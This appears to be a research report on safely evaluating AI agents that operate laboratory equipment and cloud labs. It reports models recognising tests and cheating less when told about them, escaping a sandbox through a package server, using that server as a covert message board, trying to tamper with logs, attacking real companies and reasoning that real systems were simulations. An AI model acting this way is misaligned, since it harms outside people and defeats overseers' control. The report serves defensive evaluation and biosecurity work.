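The first row appears to show excellent agreement, and Yu and colleagues take it as support for using a closely matched simulation to study this model. Ten of the 16 tasks had identical counts in both settings, but these were all tasks where the model succeeded in every trial or failed in every trial. On the other six, where it sometimes succeeded, the simulated and real counts always differed by one. A simulation can reliably identify tasks that are trivial or hopeless for a model and still give imprecise estimates of its success rate on the tasks in between, and three trials per task are too few to measure how imprecise those estimates are.

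Matching the simulation to the real setup also took a lot of physical work. The researchers weighed objects, adjusted the simulated friction until they slid as they did on the real table, and tuned the softness of a simulated jelly by watching a real one deform. An evaluator who does the same needs the equipment before the simulation is trustworthy, so the simulation would reduce the number of physical runs without eliminating them.

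The humanoid's result shows that a simulator validated on one machine may not be accurate enough for another. The three fixed-base robots scored within six percentage points of their simulated results, while the G1 scored 51 points lower than in simulation. For two of the fixed-base robots, the researchers also reproduced the starting layout of each real trial in simulation and compared outcomes. The outcomes matched in 95 percent of trials on one robot and 90 percent on the other. That is impressive, but even at 95 percent, the simulated outcome was wrong in four of 80 trials.

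Simulated rankings can be wrong too. Code as Policies beat Instruct2Act by 11 points in simulation but finished slightly behind it on the real robot. An evaluator who gave physical access to the system with the higher simulated score would have chosen Code as Policies, whose performance dropped more in the move to hardware.

Laboratory work adds liquids, which are harder to simulate than solid objects. *MATTERIX* (2026), which presents a digital twin for chemistry laboratories, reports that nine of 12 real attempts to pick up and place objects succeeded, as did 90 percent of pouring attempts. The amounts poured still differed from those in the simulation because of the starting volumes, small variations in the beakers and the way real liquid moves. In *LabVLA* (2026), a robot model trained on simulated data transferred well to a real arm, but its pouring success rate fell from 86 to 72 percent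 when the bench was cluttered and the target had moved. In *RoboChemGym* (2026), the best training method succeeded in 29 to 42 percent of real attempts at weighing solids and adding a liquid reagent, depending on the layout.

Some laboratory simulators have no physical results yet. *Pipette* (2026) covers 12 tasks in simulation and leaves real sensing, lighting, materials and contact for later work. A high score in such a simulator is therefore weak grounds for relaxing the containment of a physical run.

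All these studies measure whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did any damage. A simulator could predict success almost perfectly and still miss a one-in-a-thousand failure that breaks a flask or a finger. In Yu and colleagues' simulation, when the arm collided, the simulator stopped the action and returned a message to the model. On the real arms, the researchers needed protective stops and an operator who could take over.

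### Whether a model behaves differently in a simulation

A simulation could also mislead an evaluator if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would with real equipment. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers the wider problem of overseeing agents. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

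The figure shows that this model's reasoning raised the possibility of a test almost every time. The model may have considered that possibility without believing it, and the figure does not show whether it acted differently as a result. The figure covers one model in one test, and 凤凰网's account does not connect that test with simulated equipment. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary work. If the model wondered about tests just as often while running a real pump, doing so would not help it tell a test from real work.

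There is some evidence, though less, that such thoughts change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but cut the previous version, Fable 5.1's, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and an explicit announcement is a much stronger hint than a slightly unrealistic instrument. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong user, cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, but Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

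Making the simulation more convincing may help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a simulated deployment that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from records of real use. But in another set of UK AISI tests, every model could reliably distinguish the evaluation scenarios from deployment data when asked. Both results concern software. Simulated equipment might be easier to recognise, for instance if its readings arrive too quickly or contain no noise, but this is an untested guess.

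The opposite mistake, taking real equipment for a simulation, may be more dangerous because it gives the model less reason to be careful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July security incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

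Evaluators can mistakenly tell a model that a real system is a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The same mistake could happen on a test bench if someone left a real valve connected to equipment described in the instructions as a simulator.

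How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the test checks whether an agent's script would drive eight tips into a trough that is too short, the simulator's result is valid regardless of what the model suspects, provided the model is trying to do the task properly. If the test checks whether the agent would stay within its scope when a shortcut is available, good behavior in simulation is much weaker evidence. A failure in simulation still counts against the model in either test.

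### Published reasons for moving to live hardware

The most common reason a simulation is not enough is that it includes only the physics its developers thought to add. Delley and colleagues needed real liquid to discover that the dye was settling. They also cite protein design, where typically 60 to more than 80 percent of the designs that computers rank highest fail in laboratory tests. Agents confined to a simulator could not learn about such failures.

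Some experiments study the physical working conditions themselves. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's experiments on protein production found mixtures that work better under the reaction conditions common in automated laboratories. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times more efficient. A simulator could have predicted that improvement only if its programmers already understood the chemistry behind it.

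Physical runs also show whether simulations and other stand-ins can be trusted. Liu and colleagues tested in the laboratory whether scripts that looked right would actually assemble DNA, and Yu and colleagues judged their simulation against real trials. There is no agreed number of clean simulated runs an agent must complete before it is ready for live equipment, so evaluators have to justify that step case by case.

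None of these reasons requires a hazardous material. Food colouring exposed the flaws in VERID's simulation, and a commercial kit was enough to test the scripts in *ABC-Bench*. An evaluator who wants to use a hazardous material would need a separate argument, based on a property that no harmless substitute shares.

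## Who may order experiments from a cloud lab

An evaluator who needs physical equipment but doesn't own any can use a cloud lab. The company that runs the lab decides who can have an account, which experiments it will accept and what it sends back. Some controls on orders are required by law, some come from the contract between customer and lab, and others are customs that companies follow voluntarily.

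RAND's April 2025 survey of cloud labs identified 15 organisations worldwide, according to *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that most of the 15 seem to be internal platforms, and counts only a handful that an outside scientist could hire, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks.

### From account to results

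The table follows an order from start to finish. It draws on Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (October 2023) and on *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025), by Brockmann, Héau and Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Step | Published control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Account | At Emerald, the customer keeps the log-in secure and answers for everything that happens under the account, even without its knowledge | Contract |
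| Customer check | Providers generally ask for personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment information | Custom, plus sanctions law |
| Experiment request | Emerald's customers must describe samples truthfully and stay within Biosafety Level 2; they must also hold any permits that restricted materials require | Contract, plus law on restricted materials |
| Review | Emerald may inspect any sample or experiment and refuse to run it for any reason; some providers screen the types of experiment that customers request | Contract for the right to refuse, custom for routine screening |
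| Scheduling | Only members of the customer's finance team may create and queue experiments; queued experiments do not start during a suspension | Contract |
| Execution | Emerald can suspend an account immediately on notice, and decides whether experiments already running will finish | Contract |
| Release | Customers may download their raw data; Emerald may destroy or return dangerous samples; some materials and data need an export licence | Contract and export law |

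Emerald has the right to inspect orders but does not promise to inspect every one, so an evaluator can't rely on the lab to catch a dangerous request.

In practice, some of this screening happens in conversation. The forum post's author expects a provider's staff to ask about a customer's protocol and goals, and reports that Emerald's contracts are said to start above $250,000 a year. Few people would get that far without talking to someone. But these conversations are only a custom, and easier ordering could make them less common. Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab powered by autonomous lab infrastructure*, a copy of the company's announcement, describes an AI agent called EstiMate. A scientist submits a protocol in ordinary language and immediately learns whether Ginkgo's machines could run it, but a dangerous experiment could pass this feasibility check.

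### The GPT-5 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes in detail the protein experiments that OpenAI announced in February 2026. GPT-5 designed reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's cloud lab made and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. After six rounds over six months, the best mixture produced a fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

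OpenAI's announced totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures cover the whole project. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in the six rounds alone. Staff also contributed to the saving when, partway through, they improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave GPT-5 the paper that described the previous record.

GPT-5 described each plate in a structured file and never wrote commands for the machines. A program built with Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, accepted or rejected each file after checking the plate's layout, its controls, the number of repeats, and whether each reagent and volume was on the permitted list. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. Software then turned the accepted files into runs of protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.

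Two flawed plates out of 480 passed the check. In one, the model tried to override a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the reactions exceeded their specified volume. The team tightened the check afterwards. In the other, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres left every well with only glucose and ribose. Staff discovered both errors after the plates had run. The errors were harmless, but they show that a correctly formatted file can still describe the wrong experiment.

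People did much of the physical work. They made the cell extract and reagent stocks, tested how well the machines dispensed them, and repeated the best reactions by hand in small tubes. The paper's credits list eight people who loaded and unloaded materials and six who monitored the lab remotely.

Staff also controlled what the model could use. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new reagents. The team asked it to rank them, bought those that were commercially available and added them to the permitted list. The team also supplied the DNA, which encoded the same fluorescent protein in all six rounds, so the model could change the recipe but not the intended product.

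These limits probably made the work safer, although Smith and colleagues present them as ways to keep the designs valid and executable. They describe no customer check, biosecurity review or safety test for new reagents, though such measures may have existed. A customer check would have added little, since OpenAI and Ginkgo ran and funded the project together. OpenAI says it assesses the biosecurity implications through its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models, but its announcement includes no findings.

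The review of individual designs also varied between rounds. In the first three rounds, a second language model criticised each design's scientific merit. In the fourth and fifth rounds, which used 110 plates, the team chose at random among designs that had passed the format check. In the last round, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by experts. From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had internet access and could use the checking program. Smith and colleagues do not explain whether it could have altered the version that determined which plates would run, which an evaluator copying this setup would need to know.

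### Export controls on samples, data and software

Export controls are laws that require a licence before someone sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. For biology and chemistry, many countries base their lists on those of the Australia Group, an informal group of 43 participants that includes every EU member state. Brockmann and colleagues examine how these laws could apply to a cloud lab order:

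- Sending a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical to a lab in another country may require a licence, and so may returning a product to the customer.
- Instructions, interim data and final results can count as controlled technology, though exemptions for basic research will cover much of what a cloud lab produces.
- Help from the lab's staff in designing an experiment might count as technical assistance.
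- Countries disagree about whether giving a foreign customer online access to controlled software is an export at all.

An unlisted item can also need a licence if the authorities or the exporter know that it may contribute to a weapons programme.

An evaluator who hires a lab in another country has to consider export law for both what it sends to the lab and what the lab sends back. Emerald Cloud Lab's contract requires both parties to obey export law, but makes the customer solely responsible for how it uses the lab and where it sends its data and samples.

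Brockmann and colleagues conclude that these laws offer only limited oversight of cloud labs. Providers have few warning signs beyond listed materials, and it is unclear how well they could verify a customer's stated affiliation. Automated labs keep unusually complete records, which investigators could use afterwards. In many countries, though, a prosecutor must prove intent, which may be difficult if people did little beyond writing the initial code. If a model wrote the later orders, the prosecutor would have even fewer human decisions to use as evidence of intent.

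### Rules on DNA synthesis screening

Many biological experiments need made-to-order DNA. In synthesis screening, the company making the DNA compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who is buying. Screening began as an industry custom. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* recounts how DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol covering sequences, customers, record-keeping and when to alert the authorities. Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?* lists basic customer details, including a shipping address, an organisation's name, a country and a telephone number, and argues that a company must also be ready to act when a check raises concern.

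In the United States, a 2024 framework made DNA screening a condition of federal funding. Under the version summarised by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), DNA makers should screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, for sequences of concern. The condition applies to laboratories through their contracts. For example, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Clause H.49* (2024) treats the Department of Energy's contractors and subcontractors as customers under the framework. A private evaluator without federal funding would not have that obligation.

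The framework's current status is less certain. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed the White House science office to revise it. In November 2025, EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, described the new version as still in development (EBRC 2025). EBRC wanted federal grant holders to buy only from companies that had passed an outside assessment of their screening by January 2026. The old framework had scheduled changes to the 200-nucleotide rule for 13 October 2026. Neither date is evidence that a new rule took effect, so anyone ordering DNA needs to check which version applies.

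European Union export licensing rules cover listed pathogens and software designed for DNA synthesizers, but they do not require companies to screen domestic orders. The European Commission proposed screening requirements in its Biotech Act of December 2025. These are not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them, so an evaluator in Europe has to check the proposal's status.

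Screening may also cover the cloud lab but not the evaluator. In the US framework, a customer is the "individual or entity" that orders the DNA (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). If a cloud lab buys DNA for an evaluation, the DNA company may see only the lab's name. In the GPT-5 project, Ginkgo's staff built the DNA and paid another company, Genewiz, to produce it in bulk. Genewiz had no obvious need to know that a model was designing the reactions.

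### A three-tier customer check

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a more thorough check, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers. They developed it for online AI tools that help design proteins, but a cloud lab could adapt much of it.

In the first tier, a researcher would apply through a university, company or similar body, which would confirm the researcher's identity and vouch for the project. The company hosting the tool would decide which institutions to trust, require more of them for riskier tools, and refuse anyone on government exclusion lists. In the second tier, software would screen what the researcher produces. The third tier would be monitoring for patterns over time that don't fit the researcher's declared purpose, and a person would review the case before the hosting company suspended anyone.

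The same result can be innocent or worrying depending on the declared purpose. Someone developing an influenza vaccine has good reason to generate sequences that resemble influenza proteins, but someone who declared a study of mitochondrial genomes would face a closer review for generating them.

Feldman and colleagues report no trial of the scheme, and they acknowledge that hosts would have to work out the thresholds for review through experience. They also accept that careful misuse by someone with a genuine affiliation would be hard to detect. Evaluations would complicate review, because an agent might order hundreds of varied mixtures in a week, which could be normal for the test but look suspicious from a human researcher.

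### When a model writes the orders

These checks mostly assume that a person places the order. Under Emerald's terms, its lab "may be used only by a human being" through Emerald's own interfaces, and several kinds of automated access need written permission in advance. It is unclear from the terms whether a person who clicks "submit" on a model's protocol satisfies that rule. Ginkgo Bioworks seems more open to AI agents, since a web page for its Cloud Lab lists an interface for them alongside the protocols on sale.

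An identity check would normally apply to the account holder, such as a university or testing institute. It could confirm that the account holder is real and permitted to buy the service, but not which model was writing the orders, what tools the model had or who had written its instructions. An evaluator could replace the model halfway through a project and the lab might never notice. Ginkgo Bioworks' *General Terms & Conditions*, which cover its equipment and software, define an authorised user as an employee or contractor of the customer, a definition that does not include models.

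Accountability to the lab is clearer. Emerald holds the customer responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not the customer consented to it. The customer also guarantees that its experiments are not "objectively dangerous to one skilled in the art". That guarantee is risky when a model has yet to design the experiments, especially if nobody with the relevant skill will read them. A contract between the customer and the lab can't settle how the evaluator and the model's developer should share responsibility for an accident.

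Under these terms, customers also promise Emerald that they submit experiments in good faith and that the experiments won't damage equipment. An evaluator testing whether a model would order something harmful can't honestly make these promises unless a safeguard will stop the order before it reaches the lab.

It is also unclear how much of an experiment the lab should review at once. Gault (2026), in *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, warns that oversight becomes harder when reviewers look at single reagents or steps instead of the whole experiment. Gault's prototype, built at a hackathon, reads a protocol, maps how its steps connect and flags concerns such as biosafety, chemical hazards and waste. It accepts several formats, including one based on Emerald's. The prototype is only a proof of concept, but reviewing the whole protocol suits model-written orders, because there may be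 no human who has the full plan in mind.

When a model designs experiments in rounds, a reviewer cannot check every protocol at the start because the later ones do not exist yet. In the GPT-5 project, for example, the team added reagents for the third and fourth rounds that a reviewer of the first round would not have seen. The reviewer could instead approve boundaries, such as the permitted reagents, volumes and DNA, and review the project again whenever one of them changes, much as NIH's draft policy would require for biological projects. How often a person should approve orders within those boundaries is a separate decision.

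### Objections about cost, delay and confidentiality

Checking customers costs money. Brockmann and colleagues note that compliance takes considerable resources, and start-ups often have few to spare. Feldman and colleagues reply that institutions already vet their researchers, and that using those checks is cheaper than trying to predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, which current tools can't do reliably. But they give no figures, and part of the cost would move to the institutions. Independent evaluators might have the most trouble. Under the proposal, they could ask an institution to sponsor them, but the institution would have to accept responsibility for their work.

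Delay is a weaker objection to checking customers than to checking experiments. An article reposted on HEAL Security calls DNA screening one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures, and Feldman and colleagues expect most researchers to work without interruption after a single application. Reviewing experiments could take much longer. The last three rounds of the GPT-5 project used 238 plates in two months. A person could easily have reviewed the three rounds in that time, but reviewing each plate separately would have slowed the project.

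Some customers worry about confidentiality even without extra checks. One person who answered the forum question *What's holding back outsourcing to cloud labs?* noted that a lab that runs an experiment also has the data, but admitted to having almost no laboratory experience. Evaluators may have more to keep confidential than most customers, such as an unreleased model or a test they want to use again.

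The lab must see the protocol to run the experiment, so a safety review by its own staff need reveal little more than the purpose of the work. Emerald keeps customers' data private by default but reserves the right to inspect it and to disclose it when the government asks. Ginkgo's general terms protect confidential information for five years after the contract ends, and trade secrets for longer, but let the company use some of the information in de-identified form. Before sending anything, an evaluator can check whether these terms provide the secrecy a test needs.

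Sharing information between hosts is harder to defend on these grounds. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that they can't move to another host. They leave appeals to each host, so a researcher listed by mistake might have to appeal to several.

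## Closing the network and monitoring the run

A model operates a pump or orders from a cloud lab through a computer that may be able to reach far more than the equipment under test. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the model may contact during a run and how to detect contact with anything else. Most of the evidence on how this goes wrong comes from a series of incidents in 2026. In one, models broke out of a sandbox. In others, someone had left a connection open by mistake, or the evaluators had deliberately granted internet access.

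None of the incidents involved physical equipment, and the most serious ones happened in tests of hacking ability, which reward a model for getting round obstacles. A model would probably do this less often in a pipetting test, but laboratory equipment depends on the same kinds of servers, passwords and shared services that failed in these incidents.

### A breached sandbox at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The environment had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through an internal package server that did. They found a flaw in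 the server unknown to its maker, used it to get online, and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the Hugging Face incident earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board for agents in separate runs. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

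OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, after another alert on its own systems.

Tasks that the models could not solve seem to have driven much of the behaviour. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved any of 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

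OpenAI also invited outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a post of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July, and that agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors relied on. If an instrument were damaged during an evaluation, investigators would likewise need a record of commands that the model could not edit.

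### Connections left open in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. All three involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online, so the models did not have to break out of anything.

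In each test, Claude had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database of production records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third test, an internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

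Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate depends on how thorough the search was. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January and brought the total to seven runs. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, described in Anthropic's September assessment, found no further cases of similar severity.

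### Internet access granted on purpose

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access, so that they could download tools and because a human attacker would have it. The test compared two practice networks, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

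The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledges, though, that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs. That is about 21 percent, much higher than the rate in Anthropic's own review, but the two figures measure different things. The institute counted unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, and every agent in its test had open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

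The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An evaluator who reuses old network settings with a newer model could make the same mistake.

More cases followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server with a basic software flaw, and working around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the summer's incidents and their real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nonetheless cut live web access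 for its internal evaluations.

Submitting a web form can start a physical process. Ordering from a cloud lab, for example, may require little else. A model with ordinary web access may therefore be able to reach equipment that the evaluator never considered part of the test.

### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

In July, Anthropic blamed much of what happened in its tests on the prompts, which had wrongly described the environment as an offline simulation. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, which was arguably reasonable because practice networks often contain realistic details. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. But it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

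By September, Anthropic had largely changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Two experiments had cast doubt on the earlier account. In the first, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

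In the second experiment, the researchers gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the run, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. The evidence had apparently been clear enough, but the model running the task interpreted it in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still says they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

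The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped once it realised the truth, but it carried on in most of the repeats, so stopping may have been luck. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the UK incident in simulation and saw similar failures in models from other developers.

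None of these studies involved physical equipment, so applying their findings to real equipment presented as simulated is an inference. A false label could be more dangerous there, because the model would have less evidence to correct it. Mythos 5 had the whole internet to examine and still got it wrong. A model running a pump could not smell leaking solvent or hear a technician shout. It might see only a line of text giving the flow rate, which could look identical whether the pump was real or simulated.

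Falsely labeling real equipment as simulated also removes a good reason for caution. Opening a valve at full pressure is harmless in a simulator and may be what the test calls for. Digital twins such as VERID could make this mistake easier to make, because the copy and the real bench receive the same commands. If someone switches the connection from the twin to the machine without changing the prompt, the prompt could still tell the model that the equipment is simulated.

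Accurate labels would help, but Anthropic's experiments suggest they are not enough. Mythos 5 often continued even as signs that the network was real became clearer, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model will be careful with a valve just because the prompt describes the valve as real.

### Requirements published after the incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, gives the fullest list of requirements to come out of these incidents. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them internally. They were written for hacking tests and do not mention laboratory or industrial equipment. OpenAI and the UK institute have announced changes that overlap with these practices.

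The table matches each requirement to the failures it addresses. The matching is an interpretation, since Anthropic does not sort its list this way.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny network access, with a connection only to the model itself | Connection left open; access granted on purpose | Somebody has to justify and add every other connection |
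| Keys kept outside the sandbox | Sandbox breached | A model that takes over the sandbox does not find those passwords inside it |
| Check of the isolation before every evaluation | Connection left open | People can find an open connection before the model does |
| Supervised attempts by the model to escape, before testing begins | Sandbox breached | Weaknesses come to light while someone is watching |
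| Tasks that the model can solve by a permitted route | All three | The model has less reason to look for a way out |
| Scope stated as instructions | Connection left open; access granted on purpose | The rule still applies if the set-up is wrong |
| Monitoring that can halt the run | All three | The run ends when the other measures fail |

Default-deny access blocks everything the evaluator has not expressly allowed, so its strength depends on the exceptions. OpenAI's sandbox was already closed except for a few services, and the escape went through one of them. OpenAI is now adding two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster, along with controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. It also restricts both direct connections and indirect routes through shared services.

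An otherwise closed sandbox has to allow a connection to the physical equipment the model controls. The laboratory computer that accepts commands for the pump has much the same role as OpenAI's package server. If that computer also connects to the office network or the manufacturer's remote support service, the sandbox may still have an indirect route out. Industrial sites deal with this by separating their networks, and testbeds can do the same.

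The requirement on keys mainly covers the passwords that connect a test to the model, but OpenAI's experience suggests applying it more widely. Many of the company's research runs shared a single credential for the package server, and agents needed only that credential to create their first message board. A cloud lab password would be at least as sensitive. A model that found one in its sandbox could place orders without going through the harness, and under terms like Emerald Cloud Lab's, the evaluator would be responsible for all of them.

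Checks have to be repeated because settings change, and a custom configuration in Inspect can reopen the internet connection. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems. A similar check on a test bench would have to identify the machine at the other end of each connection and establish whether it is real.

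It is harder to guarantee that a task is solvable in a laboratory. The designer of a hacking exercise can confirm that a solution exists, but nobody may know whether any mixture of reagents will reach an experiment's target yield. The model therefore also needs an acceptable way to give up. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. Making a task solvable does not guarantee good behavior, since some agents in the UK test misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

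The rule about wording is the easiest to follow. Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, a model given the first wording still has an instruction not to use it. A model told it has no access has a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be fake. On a test bench, "do not open valve 3" would be safer than "valve 3 is not connected" for the same reason.

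Some evidence suggests that instructions work. Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorisation, and OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An evaluator who only wants to know whether an agent can run an assay may have no reason to remove those protections. But a hundredfold reduction still leaves some failures, and AISI (2026) argues that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

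### Monitoring that can stop a run

All three organisations had some form of monitoring before the incidents, and the UK institute's worked best. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran, and the institute is now introducing live monitoring of evaluations. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after the fact, and OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not cover the evaluations in which its incident happened.

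Anthropic now asks testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must be given the scope of the test, and it should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond that scope. Anthropic's own monitor blocks a suspicious tool call before it runs, then ends the task. OpenAI relies more on people. Its most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

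A thirty-minute delay may be short enough for a break-in that takes days, but it is long for physical equipment. A pump running at 10 millilitres a minute would deliver 300 millilitres in that time. For equipment, it is better to block the call before it reaches the pump. A monitor designed to spot escape attempts might still approve a dangerous flow rate. Ending the run may not stop the pump either, if the controller keeps following its last command.

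Tests on the incidents suggest that monitors could have caught them. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its cases. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but a new kind of failure might be harder to spot. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they had already studied, and OpenAI had used what it learned to make its monitoring more sensitive to the same kinds of behaviour.

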